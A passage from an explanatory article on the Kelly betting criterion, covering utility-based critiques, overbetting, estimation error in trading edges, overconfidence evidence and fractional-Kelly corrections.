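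The number of bets appears only as an exponent, so it doesn't affect which stake is best. Someone with square-root utility should stake the same fraction on each of a million bets as on a single bet, so the fraction never gets closer to Kelly's as the number of bets grows. The table gives the best stake on the 60% coin for four people who agree about the odds.

| Value of wealth *W* | Fall in the value of an extra dollar when wealth doubles | Best stake | Growth per toss |
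|---|---|---|---|
| −1/*W* | 75% | 10% | 1.5% |
| log *W* | 50% | 20% | 2.0% |
| √*W* | 29% | 38% | 0.1% |
| *W* | 0% | 100% | broke in the long run |

You can roughly place yourself in this table by asking whether you would take an even chance of doubling or halving everything you own. Somebody with logarithmic utility would be indifferent. Somebody in the first row would refuse an even chance of halving their wealth no matter how much they could win, and most people are probably closer to that row than to the last one. According to Ziemba, Samuelson suggested in letters that −1/*W* fits the data better than the logarithm. For assets whose returns follow the usual bell-curve model, −1/*W* leads exactly to half Kelly. Markov (2025), in *Optimal Diversification and Leverage in a Utility-Based Portfolio Allocation Approach*, also gets half Kelly, by keeping logarithmic utility and adding an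 aversion to variation in that utility.

Samuelson also considered people whose utility has both a floor and a ceiling, such as a donor whose cause can use only a limited amount of money. Their best stake is usually larger than Kelly's when they are poor and smaller when they are rich.

In 1979 he repeated the argument, using words of one syllable, in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*. He concedes at the start that a Kelly bettor will almost surely "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk". Turning down a strategy that is almost certain to leave you better off can still make sense, because average utility can depend heavily on outcomes that almost never happen.

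Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, give figures for a gambler who starts with $25 and makes 300 Kelly bets on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The median result is about $10,500, but the average is $3.2 million. Roughly half of that average comes from games with 208 heads or more, which occur about once in 2,000 games. Kelly bets are sized for games with about 180 heads, regardless of how much money the rare games bring in. A risk-neutral gambler gives those rare wins great weight, and so bets more to make them larger.

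Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2025) generalised this in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*. They showed that over a long horizon, a person with one of Paul Samuelson's power functions chooses almost exactly what a Kelly investor would choose with distorted beliefs about how often good and bad years will occur. The distortion is towards optimism if the person is less risk-averse than the logarithm, and towards pessimism if they are more risk-averse. No distortion is needed for the logarithm itself.

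An observer therefore can't tell from the size of a bet alone whether a trader has overestimated the edge or is unusually willing to take risks. In the running example, a trader with logarithmic utility who overestimates the edge at 16% will choose a leverage of 4, which means a $400 million position. A trader with square-root utility who correctly estimates the edge at 8% will choose the same position.

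### Whether the rule assumes logarithmic utility

The logarithm appears in Kelly's rule because returns multiply. Kelly explicitly denied that the rule assumes logarithmic utility, saying that his gambler's reason for maximising the logarithm had "nothing to do with the value function" he attached to money. Bankman-Fried, in "Better is Bigger", and Haghani and Dewey later wrote that the rule does assume logarithmic utility.

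Bankman-Fried was wrong about what Kelly proved, since anyone who keeps betting differently will almost surely end up with less money than a Kelly bettor, whichever utility function they have that rises with wealth. But he was right about when the rule maximises expected utility over a fixed series of bets, which for Samuelson's power functions happens only in the logarithmic case. Kelly himself acknowledged that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler compares being broke with having a fortune. Breiman likewise wrote that the right amount to bet depends "on what our goal utility is".

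So the mathematics shows which strategy almost surely wins in the end, but not whether a person should prefer that to a higher average. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* defends Kelly's side and warns that people can abuse the freedom to pick a utility function "to justify reckless behaviour". That is a good reason to be suspicious of a trader who claims to have linear utility while betting other people's money, but it doesn't refute Samuelson. Ziemba argues for Kelly's rule in practice, yet he calls Samuelson's points "theoretically correct".

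### Overbetting and average wealth

Staking more than Kelly does not lower a trader's expected wealth if the trader knows that the edge is positive and can keep reinvesting, as Demski's proof shows, because the average already allows for going broke. This contradicts a stronger claim that some gamblers make against Bankman-Fried, that even a risk-neutral trader should avoid such stakes because they reduce expected wealth too. In the table of leverages, average wealth after ten years rises from $495 million at the Kelly leverage to $60 billion at four times that, while the median falls almost to nothing.

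*Optimal strategies for repeated games* proves that the average ratio of any rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's is at most 1. This can be mistaken for a proof that the Kelly bettor has the highest average wealth. Suppose the Kelly bettor and a rival who stakes everything each start with $1 and bet on one toss of the 60% coin. On heads the rival has $2 and the Kelly bettor $1.20, a ratio of 1.67, and on tails the ratio is zero. The average ratio is 0.6 × 1.67, or 1, yet the rival's average wealth is $1.20 and the Kelly bettor's is $1.04. The rival wins only when the Kelly bettor also wins, so dividing by the Kelly bettor's increased wealth shrinks those winnings.

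Simulations can also mislead people because they tend to miss the rare runs that raise the average. In Ziemba's 700-bet example, the true average at full Kelly is about $311,000, but his 1,000 runs averaged $48,135. He also reproduces a later simulation of the same bets, whose 2,000 runs averaged $524,195, with about 30% of that figure due to a single run that reached $319 million. Overbetting makes the average depend on even rarer runs, so someone who simulates it will usually see almost every simulated bettor go broke and may wrongly conclude that the average has fallen.

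The claim is true when the edge is actually negative, because each extra dollar staked then has an expected loss. It can also be true when something limits later bets or winnings. Overestimating a positive edge does not make it true, since the $800 million position still had twice the expected gain of the smaller one.

### Betting real money on a 60% coin

Haghani, a former partner in a hedge fund that collapsed in the 1990s, and Dewey, who worked at the asset manager PIMCO, tested how people bet when they know their edge. They recruited 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young finance professionals, and gave each of them $25 to bet on a simulated coin for 30 minutes, enough time for about 300 tosses. The instructions stated in bold that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. Players could bet any amount they had on heads or tails, and they received their final balance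 by cheque. They knew the payout was capped, but learned that the cap was $250 only when they placed a bet that could bring their balance to that amount.

Haghani and Dewey calculated that anyone staking a constant 10% to 20% on heads had about a 95% chance of reaching the maximum. Only 21% of the players did, even counting everyone who finished with at least $200. Another 28% went bust, which Haghani and Dewey defined as ending with less than $2. The remaining 51% finished with $75 on average. The average payout overall was $91, while a sensible strategy would have averaged just under $240. Unlucky tosses don't explain the low payouts, since 59.6% of the 7,253 tosses came up heads.

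The average bet was 15% of a player's money, below the Kelly stake. But the players varied their bets erratically, and 18 of them staked everything on a single toss. Some raised their bets after losses to win the money back. Others kept to small fixed bets, which is safer but gives up growth. Someone staking a constant 5% had about a 70% chance of reaching the maximum, the same as someone staking 40%.

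Many of the players also gave up their edge by betting on tails. Two thirds did so at least once, and 29 of the 61 did so more than five times, although each dollar bet on tails loses 20 cents on average. Some may have doubted the instructions, since a quarter of those who answered the question afterwards did not believe the coin favoured heads. But among the 13 players who bet on tails most often, such bets were more likely after a string of heads, which suggests they thought tails was due.

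Staking everything on each flip is a bad strategy even for a risk-neutral player, because the payout is capped at $250. Going from $25 to $200 that way takes three heads in a row, which happens 22% of the time. Even if every player who got that far went on to collect the full $250, the average payout would be only $54. Some of the large bets may still reflect players being close to risk-neutral, since $25 of somebody else's money matters little to a person with other savings.

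The experiment had a small, mostly male sample and no comparison group, so the 28% is a poor guide to how often professional traders would go bust. But the experiment does show that people can ruin themselves on a favourable bet without overestimating the edge. Haghani and Dewey blame the players' education, and suggest that Samuelson's criticism may have kept Kelly's rule out of finance courses. Only five of the 61 players had heard of the rule. Even so, one of those five barely doubled their $25, and another was only breaking even after about 100 tosses.

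## Estimating the edge

Haghani and Dewey told their players exactly how biased the coin was. Traders must estimate their edge themselves, either from past returns or from a theory about what the market will do, and the estimates they act on tend to be too high.

### Noise in past returns

Take the asset with a true edge of 8% a year and a volatility of 20%, and suppose the trader has four years of returns to go on. Good and bad years partly cancel out in the average, but not completely. The standard deviation of what remains, called the standard error, is the volatility divided by the square root of the number of years:

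20% / √4 = 10 percentage points.

The trader therefore has about a one in six chance of measuring an edge of 18% or more, and the same chance of measuring −2% or less. About one time in five, the measured edge is at least 16%. A trader who puts an estimate that high into Kelly's formula will choose a leverage of 4 or more. At a leverage of 4 their money doesn't grow in the long run, and above 4 it shrinks.

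The usual test of a measured edge is whether it is at least two standard errors above zero. For an edge of 8%, the standard error must fall to 4 points, which takes 25 years. Even then, a trader whose true edge is 8% has only an even chance of passing the test, because their measurement is as likely to fall below 8% as above it. For an 80% chance, they need about 50 years. Telling an edge of 8% from one of 16% takes just as long, because the gap is also 8 points.

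Looking at prices more often doesn't improve the estimate of the edge, because an asset's growth over four years depends only on its first and last prices. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) uses the Sharpe ratio, which is the edge divided by the volatility (0.4 for this asset). When the true ratio is close to zero, the standard error of its estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, whether the trader records prices monthly or every minute.

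Those extra prices do help a lot with volatility. One year of daily returns is enough to measure a volatility of 20% to within about a point. So in Kelly's formula, μ/σ², the trader usually has a good estimate of σ and a very poor one of μ.

Even decades of real data may not show whether a strategy has an edge. In *Retail Trader's Ruin*, Darmanin (2026) tested momentum, the strategy of buying the stocks that have risen most over the past year, on 26 years of American data. He chose it as a benchmark because earlier research supports it unusually well. The 95% confidence interval for its yearly advantage over a comparable investment still ran from −4.4 to +13.0 percentage points.

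Noise is as likely to make an edge look too small as too large. But people don't usually borrow money to make a trade that seems to lose, so low measurements rarely lead to leveraged bets. A trader with no edge has an even chance of measuring a positive one over four years, and in those cases the average measurement is 8%. This trader's record looks the same as that of someone who really has the edge. The typical size of the error is easy to calculate before betting, because it depends only on the volatility and the length of the record.

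### Picking the best of many strategies

Most traders test more than one strategy and bet on the one that did best. That strategy probably had good luck, so its measured edge will be too high on average, even if the trader measured each strategy without bias. This is called the optimizer's curse. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for a choice among three options. If all three are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard errors on average. If the true values are two standard errors apart, the average shortfall is only 0.21, and the chosen option is the best one 92% of the time. The paper corrects a simulation error in the 2006 original that made the curse look milder than it is. With true values one standard error apart, for example, the original reported a shortfall of 0.22 instead of 0.54.

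The curse is worst when there are many options of similar merit. The table is for a trader who tests independent strategies that have no edge, each with a volatility of 20% and four years of data. The trader then bets the Kelly stake on whichever looks best.

| Strategies tested | Average measured edge of the best one | Kelly leverage for that edge | Median loss over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
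| 3 | 8% | 2.1 | 9% |
| 10 | 15% | 3.8 | 26% |
| 100 | 25% | 6.3 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 32% | 8.1 | 73% |

Having one good strategy among the 100 makes little difference. If one has a true edge of 8% and the other 99 have none, the good one will rank first only about 6% of the time. The trader will usually choose a worthless strategy that looks much better.

Bailey and colleagues show how easily this happens with a backtest, a simulation of how a strategy would have performed in the past. Someone who tries ten worthless strategies on one year of data should expect the best to show a Sharpe ratio of 1.57, almost four times that of the asset with the 8% edge. With five years of data, someone who tries 45 should expect the best to show a ratio of 1.

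They also simulated about four years of daily prices as a random walk, so that no rule could have an edge, and searched 8,800 monthly trading rules. The rules differed in which day to enter the market, how long to stay in, when to cut losses, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. Because a standard test ignored the other 8,799 rules, it gave a probability of less than 1% that the best rule's true ratio was below zero.

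A common precaution is to hold back part of the data and check the winning strategy on it. This works well if the trader does it once, but a trader who checks 100 strategies on the held-back data and keeps the best has repeated the selection.

Li (2026), in *The Axiomatic Trader*, derives a rough limit on how many strategies a trader can safely test. In yearly terms, the logarithm of the number should be no more than

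½ × (Sharpe ratio)² × years of data,

where the Sharpe ratio is the highest that the trader thinks any strategy could really have. For a ratio of 0.4 and four years of data, this comes to 0.32, which allows 1.4 strategies. The trader can test one idea and then has to stop. For a ratio of 2, the same four years allow about 3,000. (Li's full formula is stricter, since it also counts overlapping or persistent returns as less data.)

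An outsider normally sees only the winning backtest. Bailey and colleagues stress that nobody can judge how much of a result is luck without knowing how many strategies the researcher tried, and researchers almost never report that number. Traders who count their own attempts can estimate how much to mark down the winner before betting on it, a correction formally called shrinkage. Bailey and colleagues suspect that most impressive backtests combine real insight with overfitting, and they warn that believing the inflated result often leads to too much leverage.

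The cleanest check is to wait for new data. Bailey and colleagues praise the researchers Leinweber and Sisk for presenting a strategy at a conference and promising to publish its results on the next six months of prices. Such a test removes the selection bias, but its result is noisy. At an annual volatility of 20%, an annualized edge measured over six months has a standard error of 28 percentage points, so the test would catch only a very large overestimate.

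### Trading with people who know more

A backtest also assumes that the trader could always have bought at the recorded price. In a real market, someone has to agree to sell at that price, and they may have good reason to expect it to fall.

Suppose that, given what a trader knows, an asset is equally likely to be worth $110 or $94. The average is $102, so the trader offers $100 and expects to make $2. Half of the potential sellers know no more than the trader and would accept $100 in either case. The other half know the true value and accept only if it is $94. The offer goes to one potential seller picked at random. If the asset is worth $94, the sale always goes ahead, and if it is worth $110, the sale goes ahead half the time. The asset is therefore worth $94 in two-thirds of completed sales, and its average value across all completed sales is $99.33. The trader loses an average of 67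 cents per purchase, even though the two possible values and the probabilities the trader assigned them before the sale were right.

Economists call it adverse selection when bad trades are easy to make and good ones are hard to get. A backtest can't measure this because its trades are simulated, with nobody on the other side. A trader can measure it by making small real trades, recording the price shortly after each one, and comparing those prices with the backtest.

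Individual traders in India's stock derivatives market lost about ₹720 billion before costs in the year to March 2026, according to *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*, a study by Patankar and Rath (2026) for the country's securities regulator, SEBI. Firms trading with their own money made ₹440 billion, foreign funds made ₹140 billion, and domestic companies, mutual funds and partnerships together made the other ₹140 billion. The gains match the losses because, before costs, any gain on a derivative comes from another trader's loss.

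Ten firms took about three quarters of the ₹440 billion. Traders who used algorithms earned 99% of the profits of the proprietary firms and foreign funds, though Patankar and Rath include in this group anyone who placed at least one algorithmic order during the year.

The firms may have had better information, but the totals could also reflect individuals paying too much for options, which a seller can profit from without predicting prices. According to SEBI's press release, reproduced in TaxGuru's *SEBI Studies Retail Equity Derivatives Trading Trends FY25-FY26* (2026), nearly 97% of individual traders mainly bought options, and the only group with a positive median return was the 2% or so who mainly sold them.

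### Jane Street's election trade

In November 2016, the trading firm Jane Street lost about $300 million on a trade, even though it knew more than almost everyone it was trading with. Sam Bankman-Fried, who worked there before he founded Alameda, described the trade to his biographer, Michael Lewis. Business Insider's *In his first job, Sam Bankman-Fried designed a system...* (2023) retells Lewis's account.

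Jane Street's traders believed that stock markets around the world would fall if Donald Trump won the presidential election. The firm put Bankman-Fried in charge of finding out the result before other traders. He assigned people to individual states, and they typically called a state minutes before CNN, and occasionally hours before. They called the Florida panhandle five minutes before CNN, and its votes raised Trump's chances in the firm's model from 5% to 60%. The firm's traders bet that stocks would fall, with positions of $250 million in foreign markets and several billion dollars in the S&P 500. When Bankman-Fried went to bed, the firm was up about $300 million. Three hours later, American stocks had rallied and it was down about $300 million.

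Evidence supported the belief that stocks would fall. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2016), in *What do financial markets think of the 2016 election?*, studied the evening of the first presidential debate, when Hillary Clinton's chances on a betting market rose from 63% to 69%. Stocks rose in the United States, Britain and Asia, and the economists attributed the price changes to the debate because markets are usually quiet at that hour. Five days before the vote, KPBS (2016) reported their conclusion that a Trump victory would lower these markets by 10 to 15%.

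The method scales up a small price change. If stocks gain 0.7% when Clinton's chances rise by 6 points, then they should be worth 0.7% × 100/6, or about 12%, more if Clinton is certain to win than if Trump is. By the same reasoning, a jump in Trump's chances from 5% to 60% should lower stocks by almost 7%. Someone who learned of that jump five minutes early would seem to have an enormous edge.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2018) re-examined the episode in *The "Standard Error" of Event Studies*. Data from four separate periods before the election had all implied that the S&P 500 would fall about 11% after a surprise Trump victory. Stocks fell on the night but more than recovered the next day. Because the four estimates agreed, chance error in any one of them is unlikely to explain the wrong forecast. All four measured what investors believed before the election, and investors then changed their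 minds, so a fifth period would probably have given the same wrong answer. Wolfers and Zitzewitz conclude that "today's event study may not reveal tomorrow's market expectation".

Jane Street was not the only one to lose money. The investor George Soros lost close to $1 billion in the rally after the election, according to *George Soros Reportedly Lost $1 Billion After Donald Trump's Big Win* (Shen, 2017).

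A blog post, *Election Night Bet* (2024), points to a different mistake. By one in the morning the market seemed to have absorbed the news, so Jane Street no longer knew anything that other traders didn't, yet it hadn't taken its profit. Perhaps the market was too thin for the firm to close such a large position. In that case the firm's own selling had probably helped to push prices down, and part of the $300 million profit existed only on paper. The post also cautions that Lewis is too ready to accept Bankman-Fried's version of events.

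The two explanations are fairly compatible. Early knowledge of the vote was worth money until other traders caught up. Keeping the position after that made sense only for a trader who expected stocks to stay down or fall further, and that part of the theory was wrong.

This kind of model error is hard to detect because everything the firm could check was going well. It could check its vote forecasts repeatedly in one night as states reported official results, but it could test its forecast of the market's reaction to a Trump victory only once, with the money already at stake. A trader can list the assumptions behind an edge beforehand and see which have never been tested, but no formula gives the size of model error as one does for noise.

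A model can also be right about each kind of market and wrong about how often each kind will occur. In Li's example, conditions that made up 10% of the historical data make up 40% of the next decade. Li proves that past data can't rule this out. A strategy that earns 12% a year in calm markets and loses 28% a year in crises has an edge of 0.9 × 12% − 0.1 × 28% = 8% a year if crises take up 10% of the time. If they take up 40%, it loses 4% a year.

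### Overconfidence

Many traders also trust their own judgement too much. The best-known evidence comes from customers of a large American discount broker, who chose their own stocks without a salesman pushing them to trade.

Odean, in *Do Investors Trade Too Much?* (1999), examined about 97,000 trades from 10,000 of these accounts between 1987 and 1993. Selling one stock and buying another cost about 5.9% in commissions and other trading costs, so the new stock had to beat the old one by that much to break even. Over the following year, the stocks that customers bought did 3.3 percentage points worse than the ones they sold, before trading costs. The purchases still did worse after Odean excluded trades that customers might have made to raise cash, reduce their taxes or rebalance their holdings.

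People who only overrate the accuracy of their information should do no worse than chance before trading costs. These customers did worse, so Odean concluded that they were also misreading their information.

*Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) compared 66,465 households in a larger sample from the same broker, covering 1991 to 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year, the average household earned 16.4%, and the households that traded most earned 11.4%. At those rates, $10,000 grows in six years to about $26,900 in the market and $19,100 for the most active traders. Before costs, frequent and infrequent traders earned about the same.

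Barber and Odean blamed overconfidence, but Bonaparte, Cooper and Sha disagree in *Rationalizing Trading Frequency and Returns* (2019). They built a model of sensible households that sell stocks when their income drops and pay a fee each time. Households that traded more also earned less in this model, as in the real data, and giving the households mistaken beliefs did not improve the fit. This is a good reason not to infer overconfidence directly from the 11.4%. But the model has only one kind of stock, so households can't swap one stock for another. When Bonaparte and colleagues tried to match Barber and Odean's original figures, which do include such swaps, adding mistaken beliefs improved the fit modestly. A need for cash also doesn't explain why Odean's customers bought stocks that went on to do worse than the ones they sold.

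Barber and Odean (2001), in *Boys will be Boys*, later used gender as a stand-in for overconfidence, because psychological research finds that men are more overconfident than women about finance. Among more than 35,000 households at the broker, men traded 45% more than women. Men's risk-adjusted returns after costs were 1.4 percentage points a year lower, according to UC Davis' *Overconfidence Defrauds Investors, Study Finds*. Gender is a crude stand-in, though, since men and women may differ in other ways that affect how much they trade.

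Recent figures from India are much worse, mainly because people there were trading derivatives. Patankar and Rath found that 87.7% of individual traders lost money in the year to March 2026, and the average result across all traders was a loss of about ₹117,000. Business Today (2026) reported that the share losing money was 90.9% a year earlier and 91.1% the year before that. Experience didn't seem to help. According to SEBI, traders with several years' experience lost about as often as newcomers, and around 90% of those who kept trading after two losing years in a row lost again in the third. That is close to the rate for everyone, so repeated losers were not unusually bad at trading, but they didn't improve either.

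It is hard to know what these traders believed. Some may have bought options the way people buy lottery tickets, knowing the odds were poor. Others probably trusted methods that don't work. Darmanin tested five kinds of trading signal popular in videos and courses, such as chart patterns and the advice to sell in May, and rejected four. One rule, based on whether a stock has recently risen or fallen unusually fast, returned 4.4 to 14.9 percentage points a year less than a comparable investment after costs. Results for the fifth kind, which follows trends, were too noisy to judge.

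Professionals may be just as prone to overestimating their edge. Odean suggests that people who are confident in their investing ability are more likely to become traders. Those who then do well take too much credit for it, grow more confident and end up managing more money, while the unlucky ones leave. He also cites psychological research suggesting that experts may be even more overconfident than beginners when predicting something close to unpredictable, such as stock prices.

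Overconfident and skilled traders can both trade heavily and take large positions, so an observer can't easily tell them apart. Traders can measure their own overconfidence more directly by writing down a probability of success before each trade and later comparing these estimates with how often the trades succeeded. If a trader estimates a 70% chance of success but succeeds only half the time, about 25 trades will usually be enough to reveal the error. A trader who estimates 51% when the true rate is 49% would need about 2,500.

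### Firms with many small bets

Some traders may still have an edge. The gross profits of the proprietary firms in the Indian study fell by only 3% in the year to March 2026, while foreign funds' profits fell by more than half. Darmanin also mentions earlier research that identified a tiny group of skilled day traders.

A firm can be much surer of its edge if it makes a very large number of independent bets. Suppose each bet has an average profit of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*. After *N* bets the average total profit is *Nm*, but the standard deviation of the total is only *s*√*N*, because wins and losses partly cancel. The average profit divided by its standard deviation is therefore

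(*m*/*s*) × √*N*.

Investors know a version of this as Grinold's fundamental law of active management, which Li derives in a different way. A firm that bets $1 at a time at even odds and wins 51% of the time makes 2 cents per bet on average, with a standard deviation of about $1. Over 10,000 bets, it expects to make $200, with a standard deviation of about $100, so its expected profit is two standard deviations above zero. If it makes 10,000 bets a day, it has as much evidence of its edge after one day as the trader with the 8% asset has after 25 years.

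More bets help the firm estimate its edge because each one brings an edge of its own. Looking at prices more often doesn't help, because dividing a four-year holding into 1,000 days also divides its edge into 1,000 pieces.

The bets have to be independent. If the results of every two bets have a correlation of just 0.01, then 10,000 bets provide only as much evidence as 99 independent ones, and the standard deviation of the total rises from $100 to about $1,000. The firm could have a long run of good days and then lose on thousands of trades at once because they all depended on the same thing. It can look for correlations in its past results, but if its records contain no crisis, it won't find those that appear only in a crisis.

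The evidence also applies only to bets like the ones the firm has been making. Winning 51% of a million small trades gives the firm very little reason to think it knows how the stock market will react to an election.

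## Correcting the stake for a wrong estimate

Traders who know they tend to overestimate their edges can still bet if they reduce the stake to compensate. The right reduction depends on how noisy the estimate is and how large real edges tend to be. Writers on Kelly's rule disagree about whether traders whose estimates are uncertain but not biased upward should reduce the stake at all.

### The cost of a wrong edge

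Suppose a trader uses Kelly's formula but believes the edge is *k* times its true size. The formula then gives *k* times the right leverage, or *k*μ/σ². Putting that into the growth formula, *f*μ − *f*²σ²/2, gives

growth = *k*μ²/σ² − *k*²μ²/(2σ²) = (2*k* − *k*²) × μ²/(2σ²).

The last factor, μ²/(2σ²), is the highest growth rate the trader could get, which is 8% a year in the running example. The table applies the formula to the asset in that example, whose true edge is also 8%.

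| Believed edge | *k* | Leverage | Share of maximum growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 1/3 | 0.67 | 56% | 4.4% |
| 4% | 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 6% |
| 8% | 1 | 2 | 100% | 8% |
| 12% | 1.5 | 3 | 75% | 6% |
| 16% | 2 | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 24% | 3 | 6 | −300% | −24% |

If the true edge is 8%, estimating it at either 4% or 12% reduces growth by a quarter, because both estimates are off by 4 percentage points. When errors are equal in ratio, overestimating does more harm. A trader who estimates half the true edge is 4 points too low, while one who estimates double is 8 points too high and loses all the growth. At a factor of three, the trader who underestimates still gets 56% of the maximum growth, while the one who overestimates turns $100 million into a median of $9 million over ten years. The damage from underestimating is limited to the 8% a year that a trader misses by seeing no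 edge and staying out, but the damage from overestimating has no limit.

*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2020) derives the same result for even-money bets. If the true chance of winning is 50% plus a small advantage δ, and the gambler's estimate is off by ξ, growth per bet is about 2(δ² − ξ²), so doubling the error quadruples the growth lost to it. A gambler who estimates the chance at 54% when it is really 52% has an error as large as the advantage, and gets no growth.

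In preliminary work, Aldous and Bruss found it hard to improve gamblers' results by having them allow for their own errors. Yet large improvements are possible in their model if errors are large. When the typical error equals the advantage, a gambler who bets the full calculated stake gets 24% of the maximum growth on average, while one who bets 56% of that stake gets 61%. But when errors are tiny, betting the smaller stake loses 19% of the growth. To choose between the two stakes, the gambler needs some idea of how large real advantages usually are.

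### Shrinking the measured edge

Statisticians call such an idea a prior. Suppose that before looking at any data, the trader thinks the true edges of strategies like this one follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of *s*. Zero is a sensible centre because other traders have usually bid away the profit in an idea before a newcomer finds it. The measurement then adds noise with a standard deviation of τ, the standard error. The best estimate of the true edge is

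corrected edge = measured edge × *s*²/(*s*² + τ²).

With four years of data on an asset with 20% volatility, τ is 10%. Let *s* be 5%, so that an edge of 8% is good but not extraordinary. Measured edges then vary for two reasons. Real differences between strategies contribute a variance of 25 (5 squared) and noise contributes 100, so only a fifth of the total variance is real. On average, a fifth of any measured edge is real too. A trader who measures 18% should therefore believe

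18% × 25/(25 + 100) = 3.6%,

and use a leverage of 0.9 instead of 4.5. Even the 3.6% is uncertain by about 4.5 points either way, and there is a 21% chance that the strategy has no edge or a negative one.

If the true edge is 8%, the best leverage is 2, so the correction goes too far. The trader's capital still grows at 5.6% a year with a leverage of 0.9, but it would shrink at 4.5% a year with a leverage of 4.5.

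The correction shrinks with more data. After 25 years, τ is 4% and the trader can keep 61% of the measured edge. The same formula also corrects for picking the best of many strategies, provided the prior is right. If a trader tests 100 strategies whose true edges have a spread of 5%, the highest measured edge will be about 28%. That strategy's true edge will average a fifth of this, or 5.6%.

### Betting a fraction of Kelly

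Kelly leverage is proportional to the edge, so a trader who multiplies the estimated edge by 0.2 and bets full Kelly takes the same position as one who bets 0.2 of Kelly on the raw estimate. Li proves that *s*²/(*s*² + τ²) is also the fraction of Kelly that gives the highest average growth to someone betting on raw estimates.

This gives a reason for the common practice of betting half Kelly, which is the right fraction when the noise is as large as the spread of true edges. At that noise level, full Kelly on the raw estimate has zero growth on average, and with more noise the growth is negative. In the example, where the noise is twice the spread, full Kelly loses an average of 9.4% a year and a fifth of Kelly gains 0.6%. The gain is small because four years of data contain very little information about the edge.

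Li warns against correcting twice for uncertainty about the edge. A trader who has already reduced the estimated edge from 18% to 3.6% should not also halve the stake because the edge is uncertain. They may still halve it because they dislike risk. A trader whose utility is −1/*W*, where *W* is wealth, would take about half of the corrected leverage, or 0.45.

Others have worked out the fraction without specifying a prior. Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal betting under parameter uncertainty*, showed that gamblers who estimate their chance of winning should shrink their bets, and found that doing so beat ordinary Kelly in simulations and on tennis betting data. *Never Go Full Kelly*, a forum post that draws on their work, gives the fraction as 1 − 1/(1 + *R*²), where *R* is the edge divided by its standard deviation. If that standard deviation is the uncertainty in the estimate, a measured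 edge of 18% with a standard error of 10% gives an *R* of 1.8, a fraction of 76% and leverage of 3.4, nearly four times the 0.9 above.

The two answers differ because the quick rule is the shrinkage formula with *s* set equal to the measured edge. Using it assumes that an edge of 18% is quite ordinary, so it corrects for noise but not for how implausible the result is. Other methods give different answers. *Modified Kelly Criteria*, a paper on sports betting, found smaller stakes than Kelly's in every case it studied, but the size of the cut depended strongly on the penalties chosen for different errors.

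Bettors can also shrink towards the odds on offer. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and costs *q*, the Kelly stake for someone who believes the probability is *p* is (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*). Suppose the bettor replaces *p* with a blend, *wp* + (1 − *w*)*q*, that gives their own view a weight of *w*. The stake becomes

(*wp* + (1 − *w*)*q* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) = *w* × (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*),

which is the fraction *w* of the original, as Morse also shows. In *Never Go Full Kelly*, half Kelly suits somebody who knows as much as the market but knows different things, and zero suits somebody who knows nothing the market doesn't. The post quotes the blogger Zvi on what he would do if an election model gave a candidate 90% and the market gave 62%. He would put the chance at about 80%, which cuts the Kelly stake from 74% of his wealth to 47%.

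In *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025) propose a more elaborate correction that uses options. They consider a stock that rises or falls by a set factor each period, and a trader who misjudges the size of those moves. If the moves are larger than expected, a Kelly portfolio that buys put options (which pay out when the price falls below a set level) grows faster than one without options. If they are smaller, a portfolio that sells put options does better. The trader splits the money between the two option portfolios. The faster-growing one eventually makes up almost all the wealth, so the combination ends up growing at the better rate. In simulations this worked over 300 periods but not over five.

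The method works only if option prices contain the same mistake the trader is making. It also doesn't protect a trader who is wrong only about the chance of a rise, such as one who thinks a good year has a 70% chance when the true chance is 50%. Lillo and colleagues prove that Kelly portfolios with and without options have identical payoffs when the trader estimates the size of the moves correctly, so both halves of the mixture would be the same oversized bet.

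### Whether uncertainty alone is a reason to bet less

A trader who tends to overestimate their edge should clearly bet less than the formula gives. The right stake is less obvious when the trader's estimates are uncertain but right on average.

Suppose a gambler betting at even money thinks a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 50% or 70%. The overall chance of heads on a single toss is then 60%. Any given stake produces the same average logarithm of wealth as it would if the gambler knew the chance was 60%, so the Kelly stake is 20% of the gambler's wealth in both cases. *Portfolio choice and the Bayesian Kelly criterion* (Browne and Whitt, 1996) extends this to a series of bets. A gambler with logarithmic utility should base each stake on the current average estimate, which is updated as results come in.

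*Never Go Full Kelly* argues that any uncertainty about the probability is a reason to bet less than Kelly. It holds the true probability fixed and lets the gambler's estimates vary around it, so the stakes vary too. Stakes that are too large do more harm than stakes that are too small. A commenter, Abram, objects that the stated probability already includes the uncertainty. If events that a gambler gives 70% come true 70% of the time, the usual argument for full Kelly applies. If only 60% come true, the gambler should correct the probability and then bet full Kelly. The post's author answers that the argument had assumed calibrated probabilities all along, and that "being calibrated isn't the same as being right". Abram replies that this concedes the point.

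Abram is right about calibrated probabilities, but the post's advice is good for raw measurements. An estimate is unbiased if its errors average zero for any given true edge, and calibrated if the true edge averages 18% when the trader estimates 18%. Aldous and Bruss draw this distinction and add that it matters little when errors are small, but in trading they are often huge. The measured edge of 18% came from an unbiased method, yet the true edge behind such measurements averages only 3.6%. The trader should therefore bet a fifth of the Kelly stake for an 18% edge, which is the same as the full Kelly stake for a 3.6% edge.

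Downey (2023), in *Why fractional Kelly?*, simulated an even-money bet whose chance of winning varied randomly from bet to bet around an average of 70%. The Kelly stake for a constant 70% chance is 40%. The best stake fell only to 38% when the standard deviation was 5 points, and to 36% when it was 20 points. The drop to 38% is probably an accident of the simulation, since the average chance hadn't changed. One fewer win per hundred bets is enough to cause it.

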